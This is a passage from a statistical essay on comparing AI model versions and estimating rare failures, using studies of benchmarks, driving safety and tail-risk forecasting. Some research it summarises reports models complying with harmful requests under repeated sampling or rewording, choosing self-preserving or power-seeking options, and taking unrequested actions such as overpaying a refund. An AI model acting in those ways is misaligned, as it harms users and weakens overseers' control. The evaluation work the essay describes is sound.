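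Stricter scoring can reveal far more negative flips. Irankhah and Arif tested three new search tools on questions that require information from more than one passage. When finding any relevant passage counted as success, the new tools lost about 2% of the old tool's successes. When success required finding all the relevant passages, they lost 12% to 17%. An assistant that answers from half of the evidence might well be wrong, so the strict figure is probably more relevant for such questions.

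Some losses persist under several grading rules. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a July 2026 study by Toloka, a company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on 711 office tasks, such as updating customer records. Each model attempted every task five times, and an attempt succeeded only if the final database was exactly right. At medium reasoning effort, the GPT-5.6 model Sol scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 models also scored lower when the grading checked only for unwanted extra records.

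### The reliable change index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, uses a different test, which psychologists developed to decide whether a patient has really changed during therapy. The reliable change index divides an item's change by the expected measurement error:

index = (new success rate − old success rate) ÷ √(*E*₁² + *E*₂²)

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are the measurement errors of the old and new versions. For each version,

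*E* = *s* × √(1 − *r*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the item scores and *r* is their reliability, estimated by checking how well the scores from half of the runs agree with those from the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli tested two updates of small models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and ran each item ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but in physics it had only 0.66 reliable gains for every reliable loss. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but had 0.80 gains per loss in law. Each update had more gains than losses in its other three subjects.

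For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the index with a single run of each version, in which the model always chose the most likely word. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 reliable changes. They showed changes on 329 items, but 83 of those had no reliable change according to the index.

The index is an imperfect standard for that comparison because it applies the same measurement error to every item. Many items are ones a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Their results vary very little between runs, which makes the estimated error too small for the rest. For both updates, a change of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable, but an item whose chance of success stayed at 50% would change by at least that much in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli suggests statistical models that handle uneven variation better. One of these, the beta-binomial, fitted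 results from AI agents better than an ordinary binomial model in work by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

Run-to-run variation can't explain most of Qwen's changes, because the median reliable change was 90 points. Llama's numbers are less certain, because Cacioli reports a total of 426 reliably changed items in some places and 591 in others.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels, and only 5% of shuffles produced more than 299 reliable losses for Qwen. Its actual 254 losses were below that limit, but this may not show that they were noise. A limit of 299 is about what we would expect if the shuffle swapped all of an item's results together, which keeps the size of every change and randomises only its direction. Qwen's 560 changed items would then split into about 280 gains and 280 losses, with 299 near the upper end of the usual range. With such a shuffle, losses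 must fall below the limit whenever gains outnumber them, however real the losses are. Shuffling the individual runs, as Xu and Wu did, would test whether the losses exceed run-to-run noise.

### Scores that drift toward the middle

Items with extreme scores tend to move toward the middle when retested. Suppose both versions have an 80% chance of getting an item right, and each tries it ten times. The old version has an 11% chance of getting it right all ten times. Even when it does, the new version will get it right eight times on average. Anyone who looks only at items with perfect old scores will see a decline even if the versions are identical.

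Cacioli's results show this pattern. Among the Llama items with old scores of 20% or less, 163 reliably improved and none declined. Among those with old scores of 80% or more, 105 declined and none improved. Some of this is unavoidable, because a perfect score can only stay the same or fall. But the drift doesn't explain the physics and law results, because those comparisons did not select items by their old scores.

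The same bias affects a set of regression tests that contains only items the old version has passed. Developers can avoid it by choosing the items from one batch of the old version's runs and comparing the new version with a fresh batch. When Toloka grouped tasks by difficulty, it avoided the bias by estimating difficulty from models outside the comparison. Sol's losses were concentrated in moderately easy tasks, with almost no change in the hardest group.

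### Testing whether losses cluster

The effect of item losses depends on whether they are scattered or concentrated in a rare scenario. If an update fixes 7% of items and breaks 5%, and both are spread evenly over all topics, most people who ask many questions will benefit. But if the broken items include a third of the emergency items, people who need help in an emergency will be much worse off.

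The tester can distinguish these cases with a shuffle, this time keeping each item's result and shuffling the scenario labels. Suppose a test contains 900 everyday questions and 100 emergencies, and the new version is reliably worse on 18 of the everyday questions and 35 of the emergencies. If the 53 losses were spread at random across the test, about five would be emergencies, and a shuffle would practically never produce 35. With many scenarios, the tester should compare the worst real scenario with the worst one in each shuffle, since some scenario will always look bad by chance. Measuring each scenario's excess losses in standard errors keeps tiny scenarios from dominating the comparison.

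Cacioli ran a related test and found that, in both updates, reliable gains and losses differed between subjects by more than chance would explain. The association with subject was weak, so most of the changes were still spread across subjects.

The drop in medicine that Xu and Wu recorded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is less convincing. The change in medicine was 5.5 points below the overall change. If a reliable change typically moved a question by 50 points and other changes were negligible, the average for 57 randomly chosen questions would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. With 13 fields to compare, a gap this large would appear by chance in at least one field about a quarter of the time.

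Related items can also make a cluster look better supported than it is. Ten versions of the same asthma case may all fail for one reason, so they provide much less evidence than ten different emergencies. To account for this, Toloka sorted its tasks into 86 families and resampled whole families. It also treated the five runs of a task as one measurement, because more runs make the result for that task more precise but don't add new tasks.

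Losses on unrelated topics can have the same cause. Toloka examined the tasks that GPT-5.5 completed at least four times out of five and a GPT-5.6 model completed at most once. Across four comparisons, it found 123 such losses and 30 equally large gains. In about two-thirds of the losses, the model did something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or wrote a wrong value. In one case, it correctly calculated a refund of $662 but paid $697. AI reviewers assigned these causes, and the models' identities were not hidden from them, so the exact shares are uncertain. Toloka also tested GPT-5.5 two to three months before GPT-5.6 and could not rule out that changes in OpenAI's service affected the results.

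Ma and colleagues recommend that regression tests pass or fail on groups of related items, called slices, because individual predictions change too often and the overall average is too coarse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping for AI systems that repair software. The method looks for similar tasks on which the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails, runs a few tasks from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by their risk of regression. It found regressed groups earlier than a random order did, but random order is a weak baseline. Because the old results help define the groups, a group of old successes can appear to decline by chance, so new runs of the old version are useful here too.

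No clustering test can make up for a lack of items. If a new version breaks 35% of emergencies in general and the test includes only five, there is a 43% chance that it breaks none or just one of those five. A single loss among five would not be unusual even if losses were scattered at random.

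## Measuring failures too rare for an ordinary test set

In the worked example, even a large test of 10,000 random requests contains only about ten emergencies. The old version would probably fail in one or none, and the new version in about four. With numbers that small, the difference could be luck.

Two settings determine how many emergencies are enough. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates and *m* is their average, each version needs

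*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 60%, the formula gives 21.1, so the tester needs 22 emergencies per version, or about 22,000 random requests. With only ten emergencies, the power is 46%, and the test would miss the loss more often than not.

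The normal distribution is a rough approximation here, because the old version would fail only about once in 22 emergencies. A standard correction for small samples raises the required number to 27. Detecting a smaller loss, such as a fall from 95% to 90%, would take 435 emergencies per version, or 435,000 random requests.

The overall gain is much easier to detect. By the same formula, about 3,900 random requests per version are enough to show success rising from 89.5% to 91.4%. Only about four of those 3,900 would be emergencies, so a random test will usually confirm the gain long before it has much chance of revealing the loss.

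### Sampling rare scenarios more heavily

A tester who deliberately collects 22 emergencies doesn't need the other 21,978 requests. More generally, the tester can choose how many items to take from each scenario and correct for that choice afterwards:

overall success = sum of (frequency of scenario × successes in scenario ÷ items in scenario)

Suppose a test of 1,000 items includes 200 emergencies, and both versions perform exactly as expected.

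| Scenario | Items | Frequency in use | Old version succeeds | New version succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 600 | 95% | 540 | 552 |
| Specialist questions | 200 | 4.9% | 160 | 160 |
| Medical emergencies | 200 | 0.1% | 190 | 120 |
| Plain average of the test | 1,000 | | 89.0% | 83.2% |
| Reweighted by frequency | | | 89.5% | 91.4% |

The plain average makes the new version look almost six points worse because emergencies make up a fifth of the test. Reweighting restores the correct overall rates. The test also measures the 35-point loss in emergencies to within about 7 points, whereas 1,000 random requests would contain about one emergency. But the margin of error on the new version's overall success rate grows from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

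The formula assumes that the frequencies are right and that the items in each scenario resemble the real requests there. The second assumption is harder to meet. With the classifier described earlier, someone would have to read about 270 flagged requests to find 22 real emergencies, and that sample would still leave out the emergencies the classifier missed. Those may be the vaguely worded ones, which the model could also misunderstand. The tester can reduce this bias by also reading some unflagged requests and weighting each item by one divided by its chance of selection.

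Cases that people write themselves can be easier or harder than real ones. A written emergency that lists every symptom may be easier than a real message, and an elaborate one may be harder than anything users send. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, gives an extreme example from a study of large IBM systems, which found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. If constructed tests find only such bugs, fixing them may improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years.

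Some of this bias is acceptable when comparing two versions. If the written cases are similarly too easy for both, the absolute success rates will be wrong, but a large loss should still show. The comparison fails when the artificial feature hides the change itself. For example, test cases that contain all the relevant details could not have revealed GPT-5.4's weakness at asking for missing details.

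Heavier sampling also works only for scenarios that someone has thought of. Random real requests can reveal others, which is a good reason to keep some in every test.

### When a test finds no failures

A clean result still allows for some failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

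(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A version that handles all 22 emergencies correctly could still fail in about 13% of emergencies.

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, a tester needs three million requests without one. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Even a model that fails only once in ten million requests has just a 74% chance of getting through three million without a failure. If the failure can occur only in emergencies, and emergencies make up one in 1,000 requests, the tester can run far fewer tests by sampling emergencies more heavily. One failure per million requests is then one per 1,000 emergencies, so 3,000 emergencies without a failure are enough.

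The grader's own errors become serious at these rates. If a failure occurs once in a million requests and an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, the grader will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People can check the flagged answers, but they won't find the failures the grader missed.

A comparison can take fewer trials when the difference is large. If two versions have the same failure rate and answer the same number of requests, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. The chance that six failures all come from one version is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, so six failures by the new version and none by the old would be significant even if nobody knew the underlying rate. Detecting an eightfold rise like the one in the worked example, but from one to eight in a million, would take about 1.4 million requests per version. Detecting a doubling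 from one to two in a million would take about 24 million.

### The example of self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove their safety. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
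|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if no deaths occur | 275 million |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion |
| The same, if it is really 5% lower (80% power) | 215 billion |

The top row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance in that row and 518 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. They noted that fewer miles might suffice if the public would accept cars slightly worse than human drivers and the cars were actually better. Under their formula, tolerating a death rate 10% above the human one would cut the 11 billion miles to about 5 billion.

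*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised this and similar estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, since the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, but it would matter a great deal for a test that recorded two or three deaths.

Real driving has since settled part of the question. By June 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The comparison needed far less than 11 billion miles because the difference is much larger than 20% and serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21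 of these serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show a lower rate. Deaths are so rare that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to measure them separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

Waymo analysed its own record, but an independent study supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

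Testers of AI models can also count a more common failure in place of a rarer one, provided the two change together. Related outcomes can diverge, though. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes fell by 96% for collisions at intersections but by only 48% for front-to-rear collisions. A new model version might likewise make fewer minor errors in health advice but more of the errors that delay treatment.

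Much of the work in these studies went into making the comparison fair. Waymo reweights human crash rates to match the areas where its cars drive, which is the same correction as reweighting a test by frequency. IIHS judged that a person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police. Comparing two versions of a model is easier because the tester can give both the same requests and apply the same grading rules.

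In both fields, a long safe record for an old model doesn't establish the failure rate of an updated one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, spread over three software versions. The combined record mixes those versions, so a rare fault introduced by the latest one would barely affect it.

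### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Because answers vary from run to run, a request that gets a good answer in a test may still have a 1% chance of getting a bad one next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden chances to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

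1. Take a random sample of the requests that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability *p*, either by generating many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
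5. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter when the model answers many more requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For one broad family of distributions, the top scores approximately follow such a line.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of −ln *p* then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in requests lowers the latest value by a third. The forecast is therefore a probability of at least 4.6% for one request in 10,000, and at least 13% for one in 100,000.

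The fitted line also gives the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one answer:

chance of any failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single request is especially risky. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on whether models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. For each of 19 substances, they generated 100,000 requests, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also forecast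 too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given risk were off by a factor of only about six or seven.

A factor of 50 is too large to treat the forecast as a measured failure rate. Most of these tests also tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that looked for useful information anywhere in the answer, the average error was only about 1.5-fold. But that test extrapolated to at most 10,000 requests and dealt with higher probabilities, which are easier to predict. In a third set of tests, Jones and colleagues varied the model's standing instructions and measured how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points.

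The forecasts depend on the sample coming from the same mix of requests as real use. A dangerous kind of request that never appears in the sample has no effect on the line. The line may also bend beyond the observed values, and with only ten points it can shift noticeably from one sample to another. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold extrapolation.

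To compare two versions, the tester should give both the same requests and fit a line for each, so that an unusually risky or harmless sample tends to push both forecasts in the same direction. The tester can also compare the elicitation probabilities request by request, which requires no extrapolation. If the new version's probabilities are ten times higher on most of the riskiest requests, that is a warning even if neither version has failed yet.

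The closest published evidence for such comparisons is only moderately encouraging. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two AI models should generate test requests. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, while always making the more common choice would have been right 54% of the time. When the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. However, the models wrote different requests, so the comparison lacked the advantage of a shared sample.

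### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Forecasting from elicitation probabilities requires estimating them well, which takes many answers when failures are rare. If a model fails on a request once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers will include no failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. This method applies oversampling and reweighting to answers.

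They alter the model's internal activity to make a second model that fails much more often, generate answers from that model, and correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered model's probability, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

failure rate ≈ (1 ÷ *k*) × sum over *k* answers of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

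Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are failures, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

The altered model must be able to produce every answer the original could give. It should also stay fairly similar to the original, or a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the result. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' probabilities or let the original finish answers the altered model has started. They choose the settings they expect to give the least variable estimates.

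They tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. A Llama model looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B at first because it complied with fewer requests, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request. The same could happen with an old and a new version of a model, so a test that samples few answers may favour the version that complies with more requests over many answers.

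For most requests, 1,000 answers from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their tests. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, though those tests used only 20 leading questions each.

The check covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary answers. If none appear, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, and direct sampling could not realistically confirm them. The method also relies on an AI judge to recognise failures and requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer can provide but a hospital renting the model usually can't.

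Small changes of wording also make real-world risk hard to estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rephrasing one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far off when another user words the same question differently.

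To predict the risk from new requests, Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rates for a sample and used the share *F* of requests whose rate is at or below some threshold:

chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds the threshold = 1 − *F*^*n*

They used 30% of the 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rephrasings at random, so the 70% were mostly other wordings of questions already in the 30%. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any risk higher than the highest observed. Jones and colleagues' fitted line can predict such risks, but only by assuming that the line continues past the highest observed risk.

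A developer could adapt importance sampling to compare two versions by generating one set of answers and weighting it for each version:

change in failure rate ≈ (1 ÷ *k*) × sum of *h*(*x*) × [*p*new(*x*) − *p*old(*x*)] ÷ *q*(*x*)

The judge then grades each answer only once. If it misses half of each version's failures, both estimated rates are half the true ones, but their ratio is still correct. The answers should come from a mixture of altered copies of both versions. Answers from a copy of the old version alone may almost never include a kind of failure that the update introduced, so the estimate could miss the regression entirely.

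## Checking whether one version is better in every scenario

If one version dominates the other, meaning it is better in every scenario, that could settle the choice between them even when people disagree about how much each scenario should count.

### Dominance over a list of scenarios

Economists call dominance over a list of scenarios Pareto dominance. In symbols, if *p*ᵢ is the success rate in scenario *i*, the new version dominates the old one when

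new *p*ᵢ ≥ old *p*ᵢ in every scenario, and new *p*ᵢ > old *p*ᵢ in at least one

An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative dominates it. In the worked example, neither version dominates the other, so both are Pareto optimal.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe decision-making under uncertainty as a two-step process. The decision maker first discards every dominated option, a step almost all researchers accept, and then chooses among the rest, though no single best method exists for that choice. They quote Ferguson, who in a 1967 textbook called situations with a best decision rule "rare and uninteresting".

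Discarding dominated options helps when a developer has several candidates. Suppose a third version succeeds on 91% of everyday questions, 80% of specialist questions and 55% of emergencies. The new version dominates it, so the developer can drop it without deciding how to weight the three situations. The developer must still choose between the old and new versions.

Few real updates pass the test. In every comparison they made, for example, Xu and Wu found some items that got reliably worse. Longer lists of scenarios make dominance even less likely. If an update had a 90% chance of improving each scenario, independently of the others, it would improve all of 20 scenarios 12% of the time and all of 100 scenarios about one time in 38,000. Real gains tend to occur together, so the true odds are better, but each added scenario is another chance to find a loss.

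Measurement error makes dominance hard to demonstrate even when it exists. Suppose the new version is better in all 20 scenarios, by one standard error in each. Its measured scores will be higher in all 20 only about 3% of the time, so a developer who required a measured gain in every scenario would reject almost every update of this kind.

The result also depends on which scenarios are listed. Dominitz and Manski warn that considering too few possibilities makes some options look dominated when they are not, and that considering too many makes some dominated options look undominated. If the developer in the worked example had left out emergencies, the new version would have dominated the old one.

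Some rules can choose between undominated options without weights. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. The old version's lowest success rate is 80%, on specialist questions, and the new version's is 60%, in emergencies, so maximin picks the old version. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available result in each situation, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 2 points for the old version and 35 for the new one, so this rule also picks the old version. Neither rule takes account of how often each situation occurs, so both would pick the old version even if emergencies made up one request in a billion.

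### Why no change is better in every possible situation

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that dominance becomes useless as a test when the list includes every possible situation. A developer who wants to use the test therefore can't avoid arguments about the list by including everything.

Leike and Hutter study an agent that takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Leike and Hutter consider, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate, and they prove that every policy is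 Pareto optimal over that set.

The proof works by contradiction. Treat the old and new versions as two policies, and suppose that the new one dominates.

1. The new version must then do at least as well as the old one in every environment and better in at least one.
2. Since their values differ somewhere, the two versions must behave differently at some point. Take the first history after which they choose different actions.
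3. Construct an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history. Both versions act identically up to this point and collect the same rewards.
4. Let the next action determine everything that follows. If it is the old version's action, the reward is 1 at every later step. If it is any other action, the reward is 0 at every later step.
5. The old version now has the higher value in this environment, which contradicts the first step.

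If *γ*ₜ is the weight on the reward at step *t*, and the versions first differ at step *k*, the old version's advantage is *γ*ₖ + *γ*ₖ₊₁ + *γ*ₖ₊₂ + …, which is positive if any step from *k* onward has positive weight. The environment is easy to program because it needs to store only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments", and every policy has one in which it beats a given rival.

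In a chat, the buddy environment could be a very strange user. Suppose the two versions behave identically until a user asks for a synonym of "big", when the old version answers "large" and the new one answers "huge". One user might be satisfied forever after hearing "large" and dissatisfied forever after hearing anything else. Another might react the opposite way. The argument also works for models that choose their words at random, because the user can reward whichever answer the old version gives more often than the new one does.

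No modification that changes a model's behaviour dominates the original across all possible situations, even if it removes every factual error. Terrible models are therefore Pareto optimal too, including one that answers every medical emergency with irrelevant text. The theorem shows only that dominance across all possible situations cannot distinguish between versions, not that all versions are equally good.

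Excluding complicated environments would not help much, because the buddy environment has only a finite number of internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller sets of environments. Dominance becomes informative again only when people exclude situations they judge unrealistic. Anyone who claims that a new version is better "in every situation" should therefore publish the list of situations the claim covers.

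### Weighting situations by simplicity

Strange users could also stay on the list with very little weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this approach when they tried to define intelligence for any agent, human or machine. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn that into a number, they had to combine results from infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same weight. They chose to give simpler environments more:

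universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × the agent's value in that environment

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

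By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best ones would score higher.

Universal intelligence is an aggregate score that gives simpler environments more weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a policy has the highest possible score exactly when its weighted gains over any rival are at least as large as its weighted losses. Researchers call this property "balanced Pareto optimality", but unlike ordinary Pareto optimality, it depends on the weights.

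Those weights don't depend on frequency or stakes. Suppose we treat each scenario in the worked example as an environment. The new version would score higher if everyday questions weighed more than 17.5 times as much as emergencies. If the shortest program describing emergencies were four bits longer than the one describing everyday questions, the ratio would be 16 and the old version would score higher. One more bit would raise the ratio to 32, and the new version would score higher.

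Nobody could settle that question by calculation, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. A program for one machine can run on another with a translator, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and they expect that number to be small for reasonable machines. But adding ten bits to some descriptions and none to others changes their relative weights by a factor of about 1,000.

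Leike and Hutter showed how much harm this can do. For any policy that a program can carry out, even one that does nothing, they constructed a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as they liked. The machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it, so almost any other policy scores poorly.

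The same method can make an excellent agent score badly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. But 99.9% of the weight could go to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action would score at least 0.999.

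These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. They describe an earlier attempt to derive a standard weighting of machines from how easily each can simulate the others. It failed because no stable weighting exists. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine would limit the rigging, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

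Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and note that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature and society. This objection matters more for a model already in use than for a definition of intelligence meant to apply everywhere, because the model's developer can estimate from records how often each scenario occurs instead of inferring it from the length of a program.

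### Giving every problem the same weight

When the number of possible problems is finite, they can all be given equal weight, which may seem the most neutral choice. The no-free-lunch theorems show that with equal weights, no learning or search method is better than any other on average.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple version. An algorithm sees the correct labels for some cases and has to predict the labels of the rest. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, the expected error on the unseen cases is

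error = (number of labels − 1) ÷ number of labels

for every algorithm. With two labels that is 50%, the same as guessing. The reason is that under this assumption the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones, because any combination of the two is as likely as any other.

Suppose two versions of a model give the same answers to 19 yes-or-no questions and disagree on the twentieth. For every answer key that favours the new version, another that differs only on the twentieth question favours the old one. If all keys are equally likely, the versions tie on average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same point about classifiers in general, that for each distribution of cases where a classifier does well, there is an inverse distribution where it does badly.

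*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains that these theorems rule out a good general-purpose system if all outcomes are equally likely, but that some agents can be better in general if structured problems are more likely than random ones.

The usual reply is that the theorem's assumption of equal weights doesn't fit the real world. Under equal weights, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations, because the world is full of structure that a learner can exploit. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that equal weights put nearly all the weight on problems that are close to random, because there are so many more of them.

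Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the result holds for a finite set of search problems exactly when every problem is equally likely and shuffling any problem's outcomes among its inputs always produces a problem in the set. In medicine, this would mean that for every world where crushing chest pain often signals a heart attack, there was an equally likely world where the same diagnoses were randomly reassigned among the symptoms. They report that only a negligible share of possible sets meet the shuffling condition, and that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set.

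*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) applies the reply to modern AI. It argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have a built-in tendency towards solutions with that kind of structure. A model's failures on problems nobody wants to solve do not matter in practice.

The theorems therefore don't imply that every useful update must make the model worse at something useful. The losses they guarantee may all be in worlds where evidence is worthless, so a developer can't use them to excuse a 35-point drop in emergencies. But this argument relies on a claim about which problems are likely, so it depends on how much weight each problem gets.

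Even with better weights for the scenarios, a higher average score doesn't guarantee broad improvement. Hernández-Orallo notes that an agent can beat the best existing methods on average by specialising in a subset of the tasks, without improving on the others.

### Comparing outcomes from worst to best

Developers who weight outcomes by how often they occur may still want to avoid deciding exactly how bad each one is. Stochastic dominance, a tool from economics and finance, sometimes allows this. It requires a score for each answer and compares the full distributions of two models' scores. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), an IBM study, uses two forms of it.

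Model A first-order dominates model B if, for every possible score, A is no more likely than B to get that score or a lower one. Anyone who prefers higher scores will then consider A at least as good as B, however much they care about each difference in score.

Second-order dominance compares two models' average scores over their worst 1% of results, their worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. Model A dominates model B if its average is at least as high for every share. Everyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk will then consider A at least as good as B. Since the last comparison covers all the scores, A's overall average must also be at least as high as B's.

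Suppose model A scores 5 on each of three answers and model B scores 1, 5 and 9. Neither dominates at first order, because A has the higher minimum score and B has the higher maximum. But A dominates at second order, because the average of its lowest scores is never below B's. A averages 5 against B's 1 for the lowest score alone, 5 against 3 for the lowest two, and 5 against 5 for all three.

Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions. They graded each answer with eight automatic measures and combined the grades into one score. Complete dominance is hard to establish from a limited sample, so they measured how far each pair of models departed from it and used the results to rank all 12. They also ranked the models by mean win rate.

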